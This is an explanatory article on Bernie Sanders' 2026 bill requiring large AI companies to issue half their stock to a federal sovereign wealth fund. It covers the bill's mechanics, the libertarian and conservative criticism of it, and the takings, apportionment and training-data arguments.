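# Libertarian and conservative objections to Bernie Sanders' bill for a 50 percent public stake in AI companies

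## What the bill would do and who objected

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), or S. 4825, is a bill in the United States Senate that would make large artificial intelligence companies give half their stock to the federal government. Bernie Sanders, the independent senator from Vermont and a self-described democratic socialist, introduced it on 18 June 2026. The stock would go into a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. Most such funds begin with money a government already has. Schena (2026) defines them as vehicles for investing surplus state revenue for long-term savings and economic stability. Norway's fund grew out of oil income, as did Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend. Sanders' fund would instead begin with shares in companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, for which the government would pay nothing.

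Schena reports that about seven in ten Americans surveyed about the idea in June 2026 were in favor. Libertarian and conservative writers were mostly appalled. They called the plan expropriation, predicted that it would wreck investment in the industry, and warned that government votes on company boards would bend AI to political ends. But many wrote before the bill had a text, and a few misread how the tax works.

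### From a newspaper article to a bill

The idea for the bill came from a law journal article. On 30 December 2025, Jeremy Bearer-Friend of George Washington University and Sarah Polcz of the University of California, Davis, proposed in the *Columbia Journal of Tax Law* that firms that own AI pay a tax in shares instead of cash. They left the rate open, treating it as a mostly political question. In April, Polcz posted a shorter version on social media and asked whether anyone knew a lawmaker looking to tax AI. This history comes from a hostile account, the Washington Free Beacon's *Bernie Sanders Proposes To Seize Half-Ownership of Large AI Firms*. It also reports that Sanders credits the two professors with the idea.

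On 1 June 2026, Sanders proposed a one-time 50 percent tax on the largest AI companies, payable in stock, in a New York Times article, *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*. He made the same case that day in a Senate speech, *American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). He argued that the companies built AI out of humanity's collective knowledge, so the wealth it generates should benefit humanity, and that a handful of billionaires should not decide the future of such a consequential technology. Stock would serve both aims, since a share usually carries a vote as well as a claim on profits.

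Sanders wrote in the op-ed that the mechanics would come with the legislation. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* later pointed out that he had not specified how big a company had to be to owe the tax, or who would govern the government's shares. Critics had only the op-ed and a speech to go on for two and a half weeks, but the first objection came the day the op-ed was published, and several more followed from 2 June.

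The bill's text came out on 18 June with a press release from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*. The $7 trillion figure is the office's own estimate of the fund's value. Several provisions that critics went on to attack first appeared in the text, including the $200 million threshold for owing the tax, a claim on every share a company issues later, and a requirement that companies separate their AI business from their other businesses. The second round of objections, in response to the text, began within a day.

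The bill has made little progress in Congress. The Senate referred it to the Committee on Finance, which handles tax bills. Beecher Local's *Sanders bill would give U.S. stake in AI companies* (2026) reported no cosponsors the day after the bill was introduced. In mid-August, BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) still listed Sanders as the only sponsor and the referral as the last action. Sanders told reporters in June that he was talking to other senators about the bill. Roll Call called passage unlikely while Republicans control Congress.

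By the autumn Sanders was promoting a different bill. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reported in September that he wanted a permanent ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human abilities, and a pause on advanced AI development. In early December he was still pressing Congress to pass the ban, whose companion bill in the House has about a dozen cosponsors, according to Democracy Now!'s *El senador Bernie Sanders califica la amenaza de la IA* (2026). The stock bill will lapse if it does not become law before this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

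### How the stock tax works

The U.S. Senate's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* would write the levy into the tax code as an excise tax, a tax normally applied to particular goods or activities, such as fuel or tobacco. It would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from the AI activities listed in the bill, which cover data centers, computing hardware, large AI models and advanced robotics. Because gross receipts are counted before subtracting any costs, a company could lose money every year and still owe the tax.

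The bill uses gross receipts only to determine which companies owe stock. The amount owed depends on how many shares the company has. A covered company must issue the Treasury enough new shares that the Treasury holds 50 percent of all the company's shares immediately afterwards. The bill forbids using existing shares to meet this requirement.

American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?*, a critical analysis from a center-right think tank, has the simplest illustration. Take a company with 100 shares. Giving the Treasury 50 new ones would not be enough, because the Treasury would then own 50 out of 150, or a third. The company has to issue 100 new shares, which brings the total to 200 and the Treasury's portion to half. (For a company with *n* shares and a target stake of *t*, the number of new shares is *n* × *t*/(1 − *t*), and at 50 percent that comes to exactly *n*.)

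Existing shareholders keep their shares, but the new shares dilute their ownership, meaning each owner's portion of the company falls. Someone with 10 of the original 100 shares goes from owning a tenth of the company to a twentieth. Dilution is routine when a company sells stock to raise money, and it need not hurt anyone, because the buyers' cash makes the whole company worth more. Here the company receives no cash for the new shares. If the company is worth $1,000 both before and after the tax, each share drops from $10 to $5, and the holder of 10 shares loses $50.

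Shareholders would therefore bear the cost, and the company's cash balance would not change. Those shareholders include retirement accounts and public pension funds as well as billionaires. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* asked whether diluting the funds' stakes would take money from the same ordinary Americans the bill is supposed to help.

The drafters closed off the obvious escapes:

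- The Treasury receives each class of stock in proportion. If a founder keeps control through special shares with ten votes apiece, the company has to issue the Treasury as many of those special shares as already exist.
- A company's charter and bylaws cannot block the issue, even where they cap the number of shares or require a shareholder vote.
- Buying back stock does not shrink the bill. On a plain reading, a company that bought back 20 of its 100 shares ahead of the tax would still owe 100 new ones.
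- For a company that pays too little, the Treasury works out the penalty on a 60 percent stake instead of 50. Failing to file a return costs $1 million.

After the first transfer, the bill imposes an "additional tax" that requires a covered company to give the Treasury a free share for every new share it issues. Sanders calls all this a one-time tax, and critics have mostly repeated the phrase, but that is accurate only for a company that never issues another share. If the company in the example, now with 200 shares, pays its engineers with 10 new ones, it must issue another 10 to the Treasury. The Treasury then holds 110 of 220 shares, and the original owner with 10 shares slips from 5 percent to about 4.5. Stock awards count when the employee receives the shares, even if the company promised them years before the bill. Technology companies that pay their staff in stock would therefore keep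 owing the tax for as long as they did so.

A company that also has non-AI businesses would have to split them off within 90 days, and the tax would then apply only to the AI part. If the company missed the deadline, the tax would be due anyway.

The shares would pass from the Treasury into the fund. A seven-member Independent Commission for Democratic AI would manage the fund and vote its shares, including in elections for company boards. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists supplied by congressional leaders, subject to Senate confirmation, and no more than four could belong to the same party.

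The bill then authorizes Congress to appropriate, each year, 5 percent of the fund's average market value, minus the cost of running the fund. The money is for direct payments to the public and for services such as health care, education and housing. An authorization permits spending but doesn't require it, so no money would go out until Congress passed another law to appropriate it and divide it between payments and services. Several accounts of the bill, both favorable and critical, nonetheless treat the yearly payment as automatic.

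### Who objected

Libertarian critics responded quickly, and they object to state ownership no matter who controls it. Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) argued against the bill from the record of wealth funds abroad, including Russia's and Iran's. Reason's *Bernie Sanders Proposes AI Tax To Give Everyone $1,000 a Month* (2026) found a new regulatory regime in the bill's text. (The headline should say a year, not a month. Sanders estimates about $1,000 a year, and the article itself describes a yearly payment.) Law professor Ilya Somin made the constitutional case against the bill in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* (2026), published on The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog that Reason hosts.

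The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank where Somin also has a post, published DeHaven's (2026) *Trump Opened the Door for Sanders's Sovereign Wealth Fund*, which discusses President Trump's purchases of company stakes as much as it discusses Sanders. A second piece from the Cato Institute (2026) also compares the two men and relies on Somin for its legal points. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI* likewise treats their ideas as one program.

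Free-market policy groups said less about socialism and more about incentives than other critics did. The R Street Institute's *The Sanders AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act Is a Death Sentence* is an exception in tone, comparing the commission to Soviet planning ministries, but it also develops an argument about bailouts and risk-taking. The American Action Forum concentrated on competition, both in its analysis of the bill's text and in an article published before the text came out.

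The Free Beacon was the first conservative outlet to object, asking why displaced workers should justify a tax on AI when nobody taxes electric cars to compensate gas-station attendants. Rick Moran followed in PJ Media with *Sen. Sanders Wants to Take 50% of AI Profits* (2026). Its passage on Russian, Iranian and Saudi funds matches one published in Reason two days earlier almost word for word, so the two are hardly independent sources on that point.

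The Washington Examiner published at least three attacks on the bill. Whittington, in *Bernie Sanders wants to seize the means of information with AI*, worried about politicians using AI systems to advance their own agendas. *Don't fall for Bernie Sanders's authoritarian AI power grab* (2026) called "tax" a euphemism for confiscation. Kimball (2026), in *Bernie Sanders wants the government to own AI companies*, objected to combining government control with an incentive never to let the companies fail. At the Patriot Post, Gallatin (2026), in *Bernie's Plan to Federalize AI*, thought the plan would let China catch up. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI czar, also opposed it in a social media post, though he conceded that the proposal resonates even with conservatives (Ma, 2026).

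The plan also drew criticism abroad. In the Spanish liberal-conservative outlet Libertad Digital, Puga (2026) used the word "expropriate" in the headline, *Bernie Sanders quiere expropiar el 50% de las empresas de IA*. The subheading values the fund at 7,000 *billones* of dollars, which is a thousand times Sanders' figure because a Spanish *billón* is a million million.

| Date in 2026 | Critic | Outlook | Bill text public? |
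| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 June | Washington Free Beacon | Conservative | No |
| 2 June | Reason | Libertarian | No |
| 2 June | DeHaven, Cato Institute | Libertarian | No |
| By 3 June | Whittington, Washington Examiner | Conservative | No |
| 4 June | Moran, PJ Media | Conservative | No |
| 5 June | Somin, The Volokh Conspiracy | Libertarian | No |
| 5 June | Sacks, as reported by Ma | Former Trump official | No |
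| 9 June | Washington Examiner | Conservative | No |
| 9 June | Gallatin, Patriot Post | Conservative | No |
| 10 June | Cato Institute | Libertarian | No |
| By 11 June | American Action Forum | Center-right, free-market | No |
| 18–20 June | American Action Forum | Center-right, free-market | Yes |
| 18–22 June | R Street Institute | Free-market | Yes |
| 19 June | Reason | Libertarian | Yes |
| 24 June | Puga, Libertad Digital | Spanish liberal-conservative | Yes |
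| 30 June | Kimball, Washington Examiner | Conservative | Yes |
| June or early July | Competitive Enterprise Institute | Libertarian | Unclear; discusses no provision of it |

Eleven of these seventeen predate the bill's text, so their claims about how the fund would operate were guesses. The timing matters less for an argument like Somin's, which depends only on the government taking stock without paying for it, as Sanders had announced on 1 June.

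Moran described the tax as one on profits, although Sanders had already written in the Times that it was not. Other critics made mistakes even with the bill's text available. R Street, writing after 18 June, says the bill taxes gross receipts and concludes that unprofitable labs would lose money they could otherwise reinvest. Reason's second article also says the bill taxes gross receipts, a few lines after correctly explaining that companies would pay in stock. Companies would keep all their cash when issuing new shares to the Treasury, so the bill could deprive AI labs of capital only by making investors less willing to buy their shares.

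## Whether the stock transfer is a tax or an expropriation

Companies would keep their cash under the bill, but their shareholders would lose half of what they own, and most critics refuse to call that a tax. Even a news report in Axios put "tax" in quotation marks in its headline. In the tax trade press, Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity* used the word without quotation marks.

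Reason's article of 19 June describes the mechanics correctly but calls the first transfer a "seizure". It ends by calling the bill "outright seizure of property", without making a constitutional argument for the phrase. Under a Libertad Digital headline that used the word "expropriate", Puga described the plan as an *impuesto*, or tax. Puga said that half of a company's shares would pass to the state, which sounds as if the government would collect them from their current owners.

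Whether the transfer is a tax or an expropriation matters because the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation", normally the market price, when it takes private property, but not when it collects a tax. The bill offers no compensation. If a court decided that the transfer was a taking, the government would have to pay for the shares, which Sanders' office values at $7 trillion, and the fund would have no windfall left to share.

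### Somin's argument

Somin made the full constitutional case on The Volokh Conspiracy on 5 June. He starts from a point he presents as common ground, that the guarantee of compensation must at the very least cover outright confiscation. Richard Epstein and Eduardo Peñalver, two takings scholars who disagree about most political and legal questions, wrote this together. Since stock is private property, Somin argues, a government that takes half of a company's stock without paying for it has confiscated property, which the Constitution forbids.

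Somin argues that taking half of a company's stock is still a taking even though the owners keep the other half, just as seizing half of someone's house would be. He cites *Loretto v. Teleprompter*, in which the Supreme Court found a taking when the owner of a New York building had to give up a small part of the roof for a cable box, which is much less than half of OpenAI.

Sanders calls the transfer a tax, but Somin answers that this label doesn't settle whether it is an expropriation, because the government could describe any seizure of property that way. It could take over a house by imposing a tax payable in land-use rights, or a charity by imposing a one-time tax payable in the right to run it. Somin accepts that the line between taxes and takings is sometimes fuzzy, and he doesn't object on this ground to ordinary property taxes or to taxes on the income that property produces. He thinks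 this plan is "very obviously" a taking because deciding how to use property is a large part of owning it, and Sanders openly wants the government to have that power over AI companies.

Later documents support Somin's view that the transfer aims at control. In the subheading of its press release, Sanders' office promises the American people "control over the future of AI", and under the bill a federal commission would vote the shares. But an aim besides revenue isn't enough to turn a tax into a taking. Governments tax tobacco partly to discourage smoking, and few people call that expropriation. Somin needs the stronger claim that the government would be collecting control itself. Tobacco taxes leave a company free to decide what to make and how to sell it, but this tax would give an AI company a new shareholder with half the votes.

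### What the owners would lose

Somin was responding to a newspaper article, and he describes the plan as seizing 50 percent of the stock. Under a literal reading of the Senate text, however, the Treasury would receive only new shares. A defender of the bill could therefore say that the government has taken nothing from anybody, since those shares did not exist until the company issued them.

Issuing new shares to the government reduces investors' stakes by as much as confiscating half their shares would, which weakens the defense that the bill leaves existing shares alone. Under the bill, an investor whose 10 of a company's 100 shares are worth $100 would keep all 10, but the company would issue another 100 to the government. Her shares would then be a twentieth of the company, worth $50. If the Treasury instead confiscated half of everyone's shares, she would have 5 of the original 100,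 which is also a twentieth of the company, worth $50. In general, an owner with a fraction *f* of the company ends up with *f* × (1 − *t*) either way, where *t* is the government's stake.

The transfer would also halve existing shareholders' voting power. A founder with 60 percent of the votes, enough to win any ordinary shareholder vote alone, would be left with 30 percent, while the Treasury would hold 50 percent.

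Ordinary dilution also happens under rules that shareholders accepted when they bought their shares. The bill overrides charter provisions that exist partly to protect owners from unwanted dilution.

Still, the defense isn't hopeless, because legal form matters a lot in takings law. Courts are strict when a government appropriates property and much more forgiving when a regulation only makes it less valuable. Midpage's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, a case summary, lists the precedents that a defender would want. In *Penn Central* (1978), the Supreme Court set out a case-by-case test for regulations that weighs several factors. In *Lucas* (1992), it found an automatic taking where a regulation had wiped out all economically beneficial use of a property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), it found that a ban on selling certain artifacts was not a taking, because the owners still had possession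 and their other rights. Shareholders under the bill could still keep, vote and sell their stock, and would lose half its value rather than all of it. If a court treated the dilution as a regulation, they might well lose the case.

The defender might have to admit that they would not bet on a court doing so, because the Treasury would receive everything the shareholders lose, in money and in votes. That looks much more like appropriation than the ban in *Andrus*, which did not make the government part-owner of the artifacts.

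The idea for the stock transfer came from professors Bearer-Friend and Polcz. In their 2025 law journal article, *Sharing the Algorithm*, they expected owners to sue and argue that dilution makes the tax a taking. They also acknowledged that the government would owe fair market value if the transfer counted as eminent domain, the power to buy property from an unwilling owner.

### The raisin case

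*Loretto* is about a building. Somin had a closer precedent available, which he doesn't mention, and it is about raisins.

Under a 1937 farm law, the Department of Agriculture tried to keep raisin prices stable by controlling supply. Each year, raisin handlers had to set aside part of the crop for the government to sell or otherwise dispose of. The required portion was 47 percent in one disputed year and 30 percent in another, according to PastPaperHero's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture, 576 U.S. 350 (2015)*. Marvin and Laura Horne broke the rules, faced financial penalties, and won their case at the Supreme Court.

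The holding, as set out in SCOTUSblog's *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, fits the AI bill uncomfortably well:

- The government must pay for personal property that it takes, just as it must pay for land. Stock is personal property.
- The growers had a right to any net proceeds when the government sold the reserve raisins. The Court held that this money counted toward compensation but did not mean that the government had taken nothing. Yearly payments to the public out of the AI fund would presumably help the government even less, since most of the money would go to people who had never owned the stock.
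- The government could not make growers give up raisins without compensation as a condition of selling the rest in interstate commerce. Sanders' bill also attaches the surrender to doing business, because a company owes stock once it takes in more than $200 million a year from AI.

Echeverria and Blumm, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, expected the case to matter far beyond raisins, despite its slightly comic reputation. It raises the question of how takings law applies to personal property in general, from patents to cigarettes.

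A government lawyer could try to distinguish the raisin case in two ways. The first is that the growers' raisins existed before the government demanded them, whereas the Treasury's shares would be created for the transfer. The arithmetic above weakens that argument. The second, more promising argument is that the raisin program was not a tax. The Department of Agriculture was managing a market and did not claim to be collecting revenue. Sanders' drafters put their levy in the tax code, and they can cite a Supreme Court case in support.

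### The oyster-shell tax

After the bill came out, Bearer-Friend and Polcz made that case in *What A Tax On AI Can Teach The Left*, a post on the blog of the Law and Political Economy Project, a network of mostly left-leaning legal scholars. They argue that people assume taxes have to be in cash, but that cash is a policy choice. In 1929 the Supreme Court allowed Maryland to collect a tax in oyster shells, reasoning that shells were "ordinary articles of commerce". Bearer-Friend and Polcz say a tax in corporate stock fits readily within the same principle.

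Somin's objection to the AI bill is more or less the one that the Maryland oyster packers Leonard & Leonard made to a 1927 law requiring them to give the state some of their empty shells. They called the requirement a taking without compensation. Packers used to dump their shells in the Chesapeake Bay, but later sold them for road-making, fertilizer and chicken feed. Meanwhile the oyster beds were running out, and a committee of experts told the legislature that the only practical remedy was to put empty shells back on them, because young oysters need the support and the lime. The law therefore required each packer to buy a $25 license and hand over 10 percent of its shells, or their market value in money if the state preferred. Leonard & Leonard, who had packed 50,000 bushels in the 1926 season, offered the $25 but refused to provide the shells or their value.

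The packers lost in *Leonard & Leonard v. Earle* (1929). They did not dispute that Maryland could charge them a tax in money equal to 10 percent of the shells' value. Justice McReynolds wrote for the Court that, if so, nothing in the Constitution stopped the state from asking for shells instead, since the result for the packer was "not materially different".

Sanders' tax passes this test surprisingly well if one looks only at the money. If Congress instead levied a cash tax equal to half of each company's value, a company worth $1,000, with 100 shares, would owe $500. If it had no spare cash, it could raise the $500 by selling 100 new shares to private investors. They would sell for $5 each, because the company would still be worth $1,000 after paying the tax, but with 200 shares. The original owners would be left with half the company, worth $500, as they would under the bill.

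This weakens Somin's example of the house. A cash tax of half the house's value would alarm the owner about as much as a tax payable in land-use rights, so most of the alarm comes from the rate. The reasoning in the oyster case also depends on the cash tax being lawful. Both sides agreed that it was in 1929, when the tax was a tenth of the value of the empty shells, but the AI companies would not agree that a tax of half their value is lawful.

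The opinion contains other grounds for distinguishing the two taxes. McReynolds noted that the shells were worth little and that the state would use them to benefit the packing business. He also reasoned that packers wanted the shells only to sell them. Founders and Sanders both want the voting shares for more than their sale value.

Another question is how much of the oyster case survived the raisin case, *Horne*. In both, the government demanded part of a business's goods, so the Supreme Court had to explain in *Horne* why the raisin growers should win when the oyster packers had lost. It said that raisins are not like oysters, and every justice except Sonia Sotomayor joined that part of the opinion. A post on the legal blog hosted by Reason pointed out that the distinction makes sense because oysters are wild animals, and a state can claim a property right in wild animals.

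On that view, Maryland was keeping back part of something it already had a claim to, and the case says little about taxes on goods in which the government has no prior claim. That would be bad news for Bearer-Friend and Polcz, whose blog post relies on the oyster case and doesn't mention *Horne*. (The bill's findings call AI "a public resource". If a court took that literally, AI companies would be in much the same position as the packers, but Somin, for one, rejects the premise.)

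The wider reading is still possible, however. The Midpage summary classifies the Maryland levy as a privilege tax (a charge for carrying on a particular business), not a taking. And McReynolds did not rest his opinion on who owned the oysters. He quoted an earlier ruling that state legislatures may choose how to collect taxes, including in produce or gold, and a legal treatise that mentions colonial taxes in kind.

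Modern examples of taxes paid without cash support the bill less than they seem to. Bearer-Friend and Polcz point out that people already settle federal, state and local tax debts with property, and that a Massachusetts program lets residents over 60 work off part of their property tax. But the Massachusetts program is voluntary, while Sanders' bill would require newly issued stock even from a company that would prefer to pay cash.

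The takings question is closer than Somin suggests. *Horne* gives him a stronger case than the one he made, and the bill's text does little to weaken it. But the raisin program in that case was not a tax, and a court that struck down this levy would have to explain how it differs from a very heavy cash tax.

### Control as the purpose of the tax

Reuven Avi-Yonah, who teaches tax law at the University of Michigan, is one of the bill's more sympathetic readers, but his paper helps its critics on the question of control. *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, published in August 2026, calls the professors' proposal a good beginning. He discusses neither takings nor apportionment, and his doubts are about revenue. AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so the government would have to sell shares to get any cash, and each sale would shrink its stake. The government could instead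 collect more shares every year, but he thinks that would be strange in years without profits and could eventually dilute the private owners to nothing. He also warns that voters might blame a government that part-owned the companies for any serious harm AI caused.

Avi-Yonah does like the plan's potential as regulation, and he would go further. He wants the government to have a "golden share", a special share that carries control rights over major decisions. He also suggests that AI may need to be regulated as a public utility, with price controls and continuous supervision, as American governments once regulated railroads and power companies.

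If the revenue is doubtful and control is the main attraction, the levy begins to look like what Somin described. Avi-Yonah would probably disagree, because he considers regulation the main reason to have a corporate tax. But the existing corporate tax influences companies by making some choices more expensive, without giving the government a vote. Bearer-Friend and Polcz are equally open about wanting the government to have a vote. Their blog post lists building public power as a purpose of taxation, alongside revenue and redistribution.

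A golden share would be easier to defend in one respect, because it would leave shareholders with most of their financial stake, so the government would probably owe them far less if a court found a taking. Public-utility regulation would not transfer any stock. Somin, who opposes the whole plan, also says the government should restrict dangerous uses of AI instead of taking over the companies, although he surely means lighter regulation than public utilities face.

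Avi-Yonah also recalls an argument from the economist Dean Baker that makes a tax in stock seem less unusual. Baker reasons that the government is already a sort of partner in every corporation, because it receives 21 percent of profits through the corporate income tax and shares in losses, which companies can use to reduce later tax bills. He suggests replacing the tax with a 21 percent stake. Sanders' stake, however, would come on top of the income tax. On $100 of taxable profit, the government would receive $21 in income tax and, as half-owner, have a claim on half of the remaining $79, for a total of $60.50.

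### Whether the tax must be apportioned

Even if a court agreed that the levy is a tax and not a taking, it could still be a "direct tax," which the Constitution requires Congress to apportion among the states by population. *Wealth Taxes Under the Constitution* (Schizer and Calabresi, 2025) explains that each state's percentage of the revenue must match its percentage of the population. Excise taxes are exempt from this rule, and the Sixteenth Amendment exempts income taxes.

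Apportionment would make the bill unworkable. Suppose Ohio and Georgia had equal populations and so owed equal amounts, but the covered companies in Ohio were worth $10 billion and those in Georgia $1 trillion. A 50 percent tax in Ohio would raise $5 billion. Georgia would also have to contribute $5 billion, so its rate could be only 0.5 percent. A state with no covered companies would still owe its share, and no tax rate on AI companies could raise it. The bill can keep its single national rate of 50 percent only if the tax is not a direct one.

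The drafters evidently knew this, because they called the levy an "excise tax on systemically important AI activity". The label has some basis, since a company owes the tax only if it carries on certain kinds of business and its receipts from that business exceed a threshold, as an excise might require. The additional tax fits the label better because it applies to a specific act, issuing shares.

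The amount of the initial tax is harder to reconcile with the label, because it does not depend on how much AI activity a company carries on. A company with $201 million in AI receipts would hand over half its stock, and so would a company with $50 billion. If two companies had identical receipts but investors valued one at ten times the other, that company would give up stock worth ten times as much. The amount depends on the company's value, which makes the tax resemble a tax on wealth.

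Whether a wealth tax is a direct tax is disputed. Schizer and Calabresi argue that it is, based on what the Constitution's words meant to the public when it was adopted. The best-known early case, *Hylton v. United States* (1796), supports the opposite view. The Supreme Court upheld a federal duty on carriages, a form of wealth, even though Congress had not apportioned it. Opponents of wealth taxes reply that the justices thought of the duty as a delayed sales tax.

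Glogower (2024) is skeptical of the whole apportionment doctrine, which he regards as inconsistent and as protecting the rich. Bearer-Friend and Polcz cite him in a footnote where they predict an apportionment challenge, but they say only that the reach of the rule is "far from certain". The oyster case doesn't support them here, because it involved Maryland, and the apportionment rule binds Congress, not the states.

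Brooks and Gamage's *The Indirect Tax Canon, Apportionment, and Drafting a Constitutional Wealth Tax* also says that nobody can be sure how the Supreme Court would rule, and it advises Congress to draft taxes with that uncertainty in mind. But Sanders' bill contains no substitute tax that would take effect if a court rejected the "excise" label. Even the additional tax, which looks most like a real excise, would have trouble surviving if the initial tax were struck down, because it applies only to shares that a company issues after it first owes the initial tax.

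## Whether public training data gives the public a claim

Even if the levy is a lawful tax, Sanders needs a reason to charge one industry half its stock. His reason is that the public supplied the material the companies used to make AI. In the findings at the front of the U.S. Senate text, he argues that the public should share in the wealth from a public resource, and that AI is one because its economic value comes from "humanity's collective intelligence", including books, songs, computer code and conversations. He adds that a few oligarchs have "essentially stolen" the creative work of hundreds of millions of people, and concludes that the wealth must benefit humanity.

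Sanders was more careful in his op-ed, where he treated the knowledge, creativity and labor that went into AI as the public resource. His bill makes the much bigger claim that AI itself is a public resource. Someone who builds a boat from public timber may owe the public for the timber, but the boat doesn't become public property.

The findings also combine two arguments that are hard to reconcile. The first is that human knowledge is a common inheritance, which would give everyone a claim on what companies make from it, but then it is hard to see how anyone stole it. The second is that the companies stole creative work, but in that case they owe the writers and musicians who made it, not the whole country. Sanders tried to reconcile them when he introduced the bill by saying that every tweet, email and article people write is "part of AI" (Fortune, 2026), which would make nearly everyone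 a contributor. But a novelist would have a much larger claim than someone who had posted three tweets.

### Building on other people's knowledge

On The Volokh Conspiracy, Somin objects that the inheritance argument would justify confiscating almost anything. Houses, phones, cars and refrigerators all depend on other people's earlier scientific work, and his own writing on democratic theory draws on ideas from ancient Greece. The Washington Examiner similarly argues that Sanders' three houses are also products of accumulated human knowledge, and that this doesn't entitle the public to take one.

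A defender of the bill could accept part of this and argue that everyone who profits from inherited knowledge should pay something back. That is a respectable argument for taxing everyone, but it doesn't explain why AI companies should give up half their stock while refrigerator makers pay only the usual taxes.

One possible explanation is that AI companies use other people's work much more directly. A refrigerator maker applies the laws of thermodynamics, which nobody owns, while an AI company copies a huge number of particular documents, many by living authors who still hold the copyright, and adjusts its model until it predicts their text well. Bearer-Friend and Polcz argue that the models would be worthless without this data, but that can't be the whole explanation, because a refrigerator would also be worthless without thermodynamics.

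The later effect on the people whose work was used for training seems more important. Two federal judges in California disagreed about this in June 2025, in copyright cases brought by authors. William Alsup compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schoolchildren who are taught to write well might produce competing books. Vince Chhabria thought this comparison ignored scale, because one person with an AI model can produce countless competing works in very little time.

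*Everybody Should Welcome Nationalizing AI*, in the socialist magazine Jacobin, favors going further than Sanders and offers a related reply. Several tech executives have predicted that AI will destroy a massive percentage of jobs, and the article argues that if they are right, they can hardly complain that partial nationalization is unfair. This does distinguish AI companies from refrigerator makers, and it should bother a libertarian who thinks people are responsible for the harm they do to others. But it is no longer an argument about training data, because a model trained entirely on licensed text would put just as many people out of work. Its defenders would also have to answer the Free Beacon's point about electric cars and gas-station attendants, presumably by saying that AI will displace far more people.

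Somin's objection therefore defeats the broad claim that a company owes the public a half stake because it used inherited knowledge. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that AI companies owe something to the people whose work they copied.

### Suing for copied work

Somin says those people should sue. He points out that Sanders' fund would do nothing for them in particular and would only move any illegal profit from the companies to the federal government. Libertarians generally believe that stolen property should go back to its owner, so "stolen" is the word in the findings they have most reason to take seriously, but it doesn't lead them to support a federal fund.

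How well a lawsuit works as a remedy depends mainly on fair use, the copyright rule that permits some copying without the owner's consent. In June 2025, Judges Alsup and Chhabria found fair use in cases against Anthropic and Meta, respectively, but Chhabria also said that such copying will often be illegal, as The Rio Times reports in *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (2026). Alsup held that companies may train on books they buy legally, but he did not extend this to pirated copies, according to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026).

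Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over its downloading of many pirated books, and a judge gave final approval in July 2026. Authors will get about $3,000 per book, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic to pay authors $1.5 billion over pirated books* (2026). That implies the settlement covers roughly half a million books. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright suit, but notes that several people have appealed.

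Somin's remedy can produce real money. But Anthropic's settlement was for piracy. Under Alsup's ruling, if the company had bought a copy of each book and trained on that, it would have owed the authors nothing more. The settlement also pays nothing for tweets or emails, and it is much smaller than the stake Sanders wants. If Anthropic is worth $1 trillion, the government's half would be worth more than 300 times the settlement.

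Copyright owners did better in the case of ROSS Intelligence, a startup that trained a legal search tool on Westlaw's headnotes, which are editors' short summaries of points of law in court opinions. The law firm Baker Botts called the case the first federal appeal about whether training AI on copyrighted material is fair use. Another firm, Sterne Kessler, thought the Third Circuit's questions at the June 2026 hearing suggested doubt that a tool with the same function as the original could qualify. On 29 September the court ruled against ROSS. But it distinguished the search tool from generative AI, so companies that make chatbots can still argue that their training is fair use. Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending in November.

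The ROSS ruling is an awkward precedent for the idea that the public owns what AI companies use. Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, won because ROSS had used its summaries of court opinions. ROSS could have trained on the opinions themselves without paying anyone, because they belong to everybody. Sanders would charge AI companies for using common property, which copyright law lets anyone use for free.

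Still, critics can't rely on lawsuits alone. Where judges find fair use, "stolen" is legally the wrong word, but the authors also receive nothing. Congress could reasonably consider that unfair and change the law. It would then presumably base payments on what each company had copied. Under Sanders' tax, a company that had licensed all its training data would owe the same 50 percent as one that had pirated all of it.

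### The comparison with oil

Sanders also compares human knowledge to oil, though he thinks knowledge is far more valuable, and cites the funds that Norway and Alaska built with their oil revenue. Reason points out that he strongly opposes drilling, but this is a weak objection because a person can oppose drilling and still admire how Alaska shares the proceeds.

A better argument, from UnHerd, is that oil belongs, in a basic sense, to the territory it comes from, while AI companies gathered their training data from all over the world. Some on the left agree. In Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026), another contributor summarizes Cecilia Rikap's view that American nationalization is a "nationalist trap" that would do a further injustice to other countries whose data powers the models.

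The bill is open to this criticism because its findings claim the wealth for humanity, but it directs the payments to "the American people". Sanders envisages about $1,000 a year for each American, which would fall to about $43 per person if the same money were divided among everyone in the world.

Sanders could reply that Congress can tax only the companies within its reach, and that other governments are free to tax theirs. Most taxes work this way, but few other countries have a company like OpenAI to tax, and the argument makes the American claim depend on where the companies are rather than on who wrote the data.

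UnHerd also says that Americans didn't contribute equally to the training data, so their contributions don't justify an equal dividend. This objection matters less, because Alaska pays every eligible resident the same oil dividend even though none of them made the oil. Equal payments make sense for common property, though they would be a strange way to repay people for stolen work.

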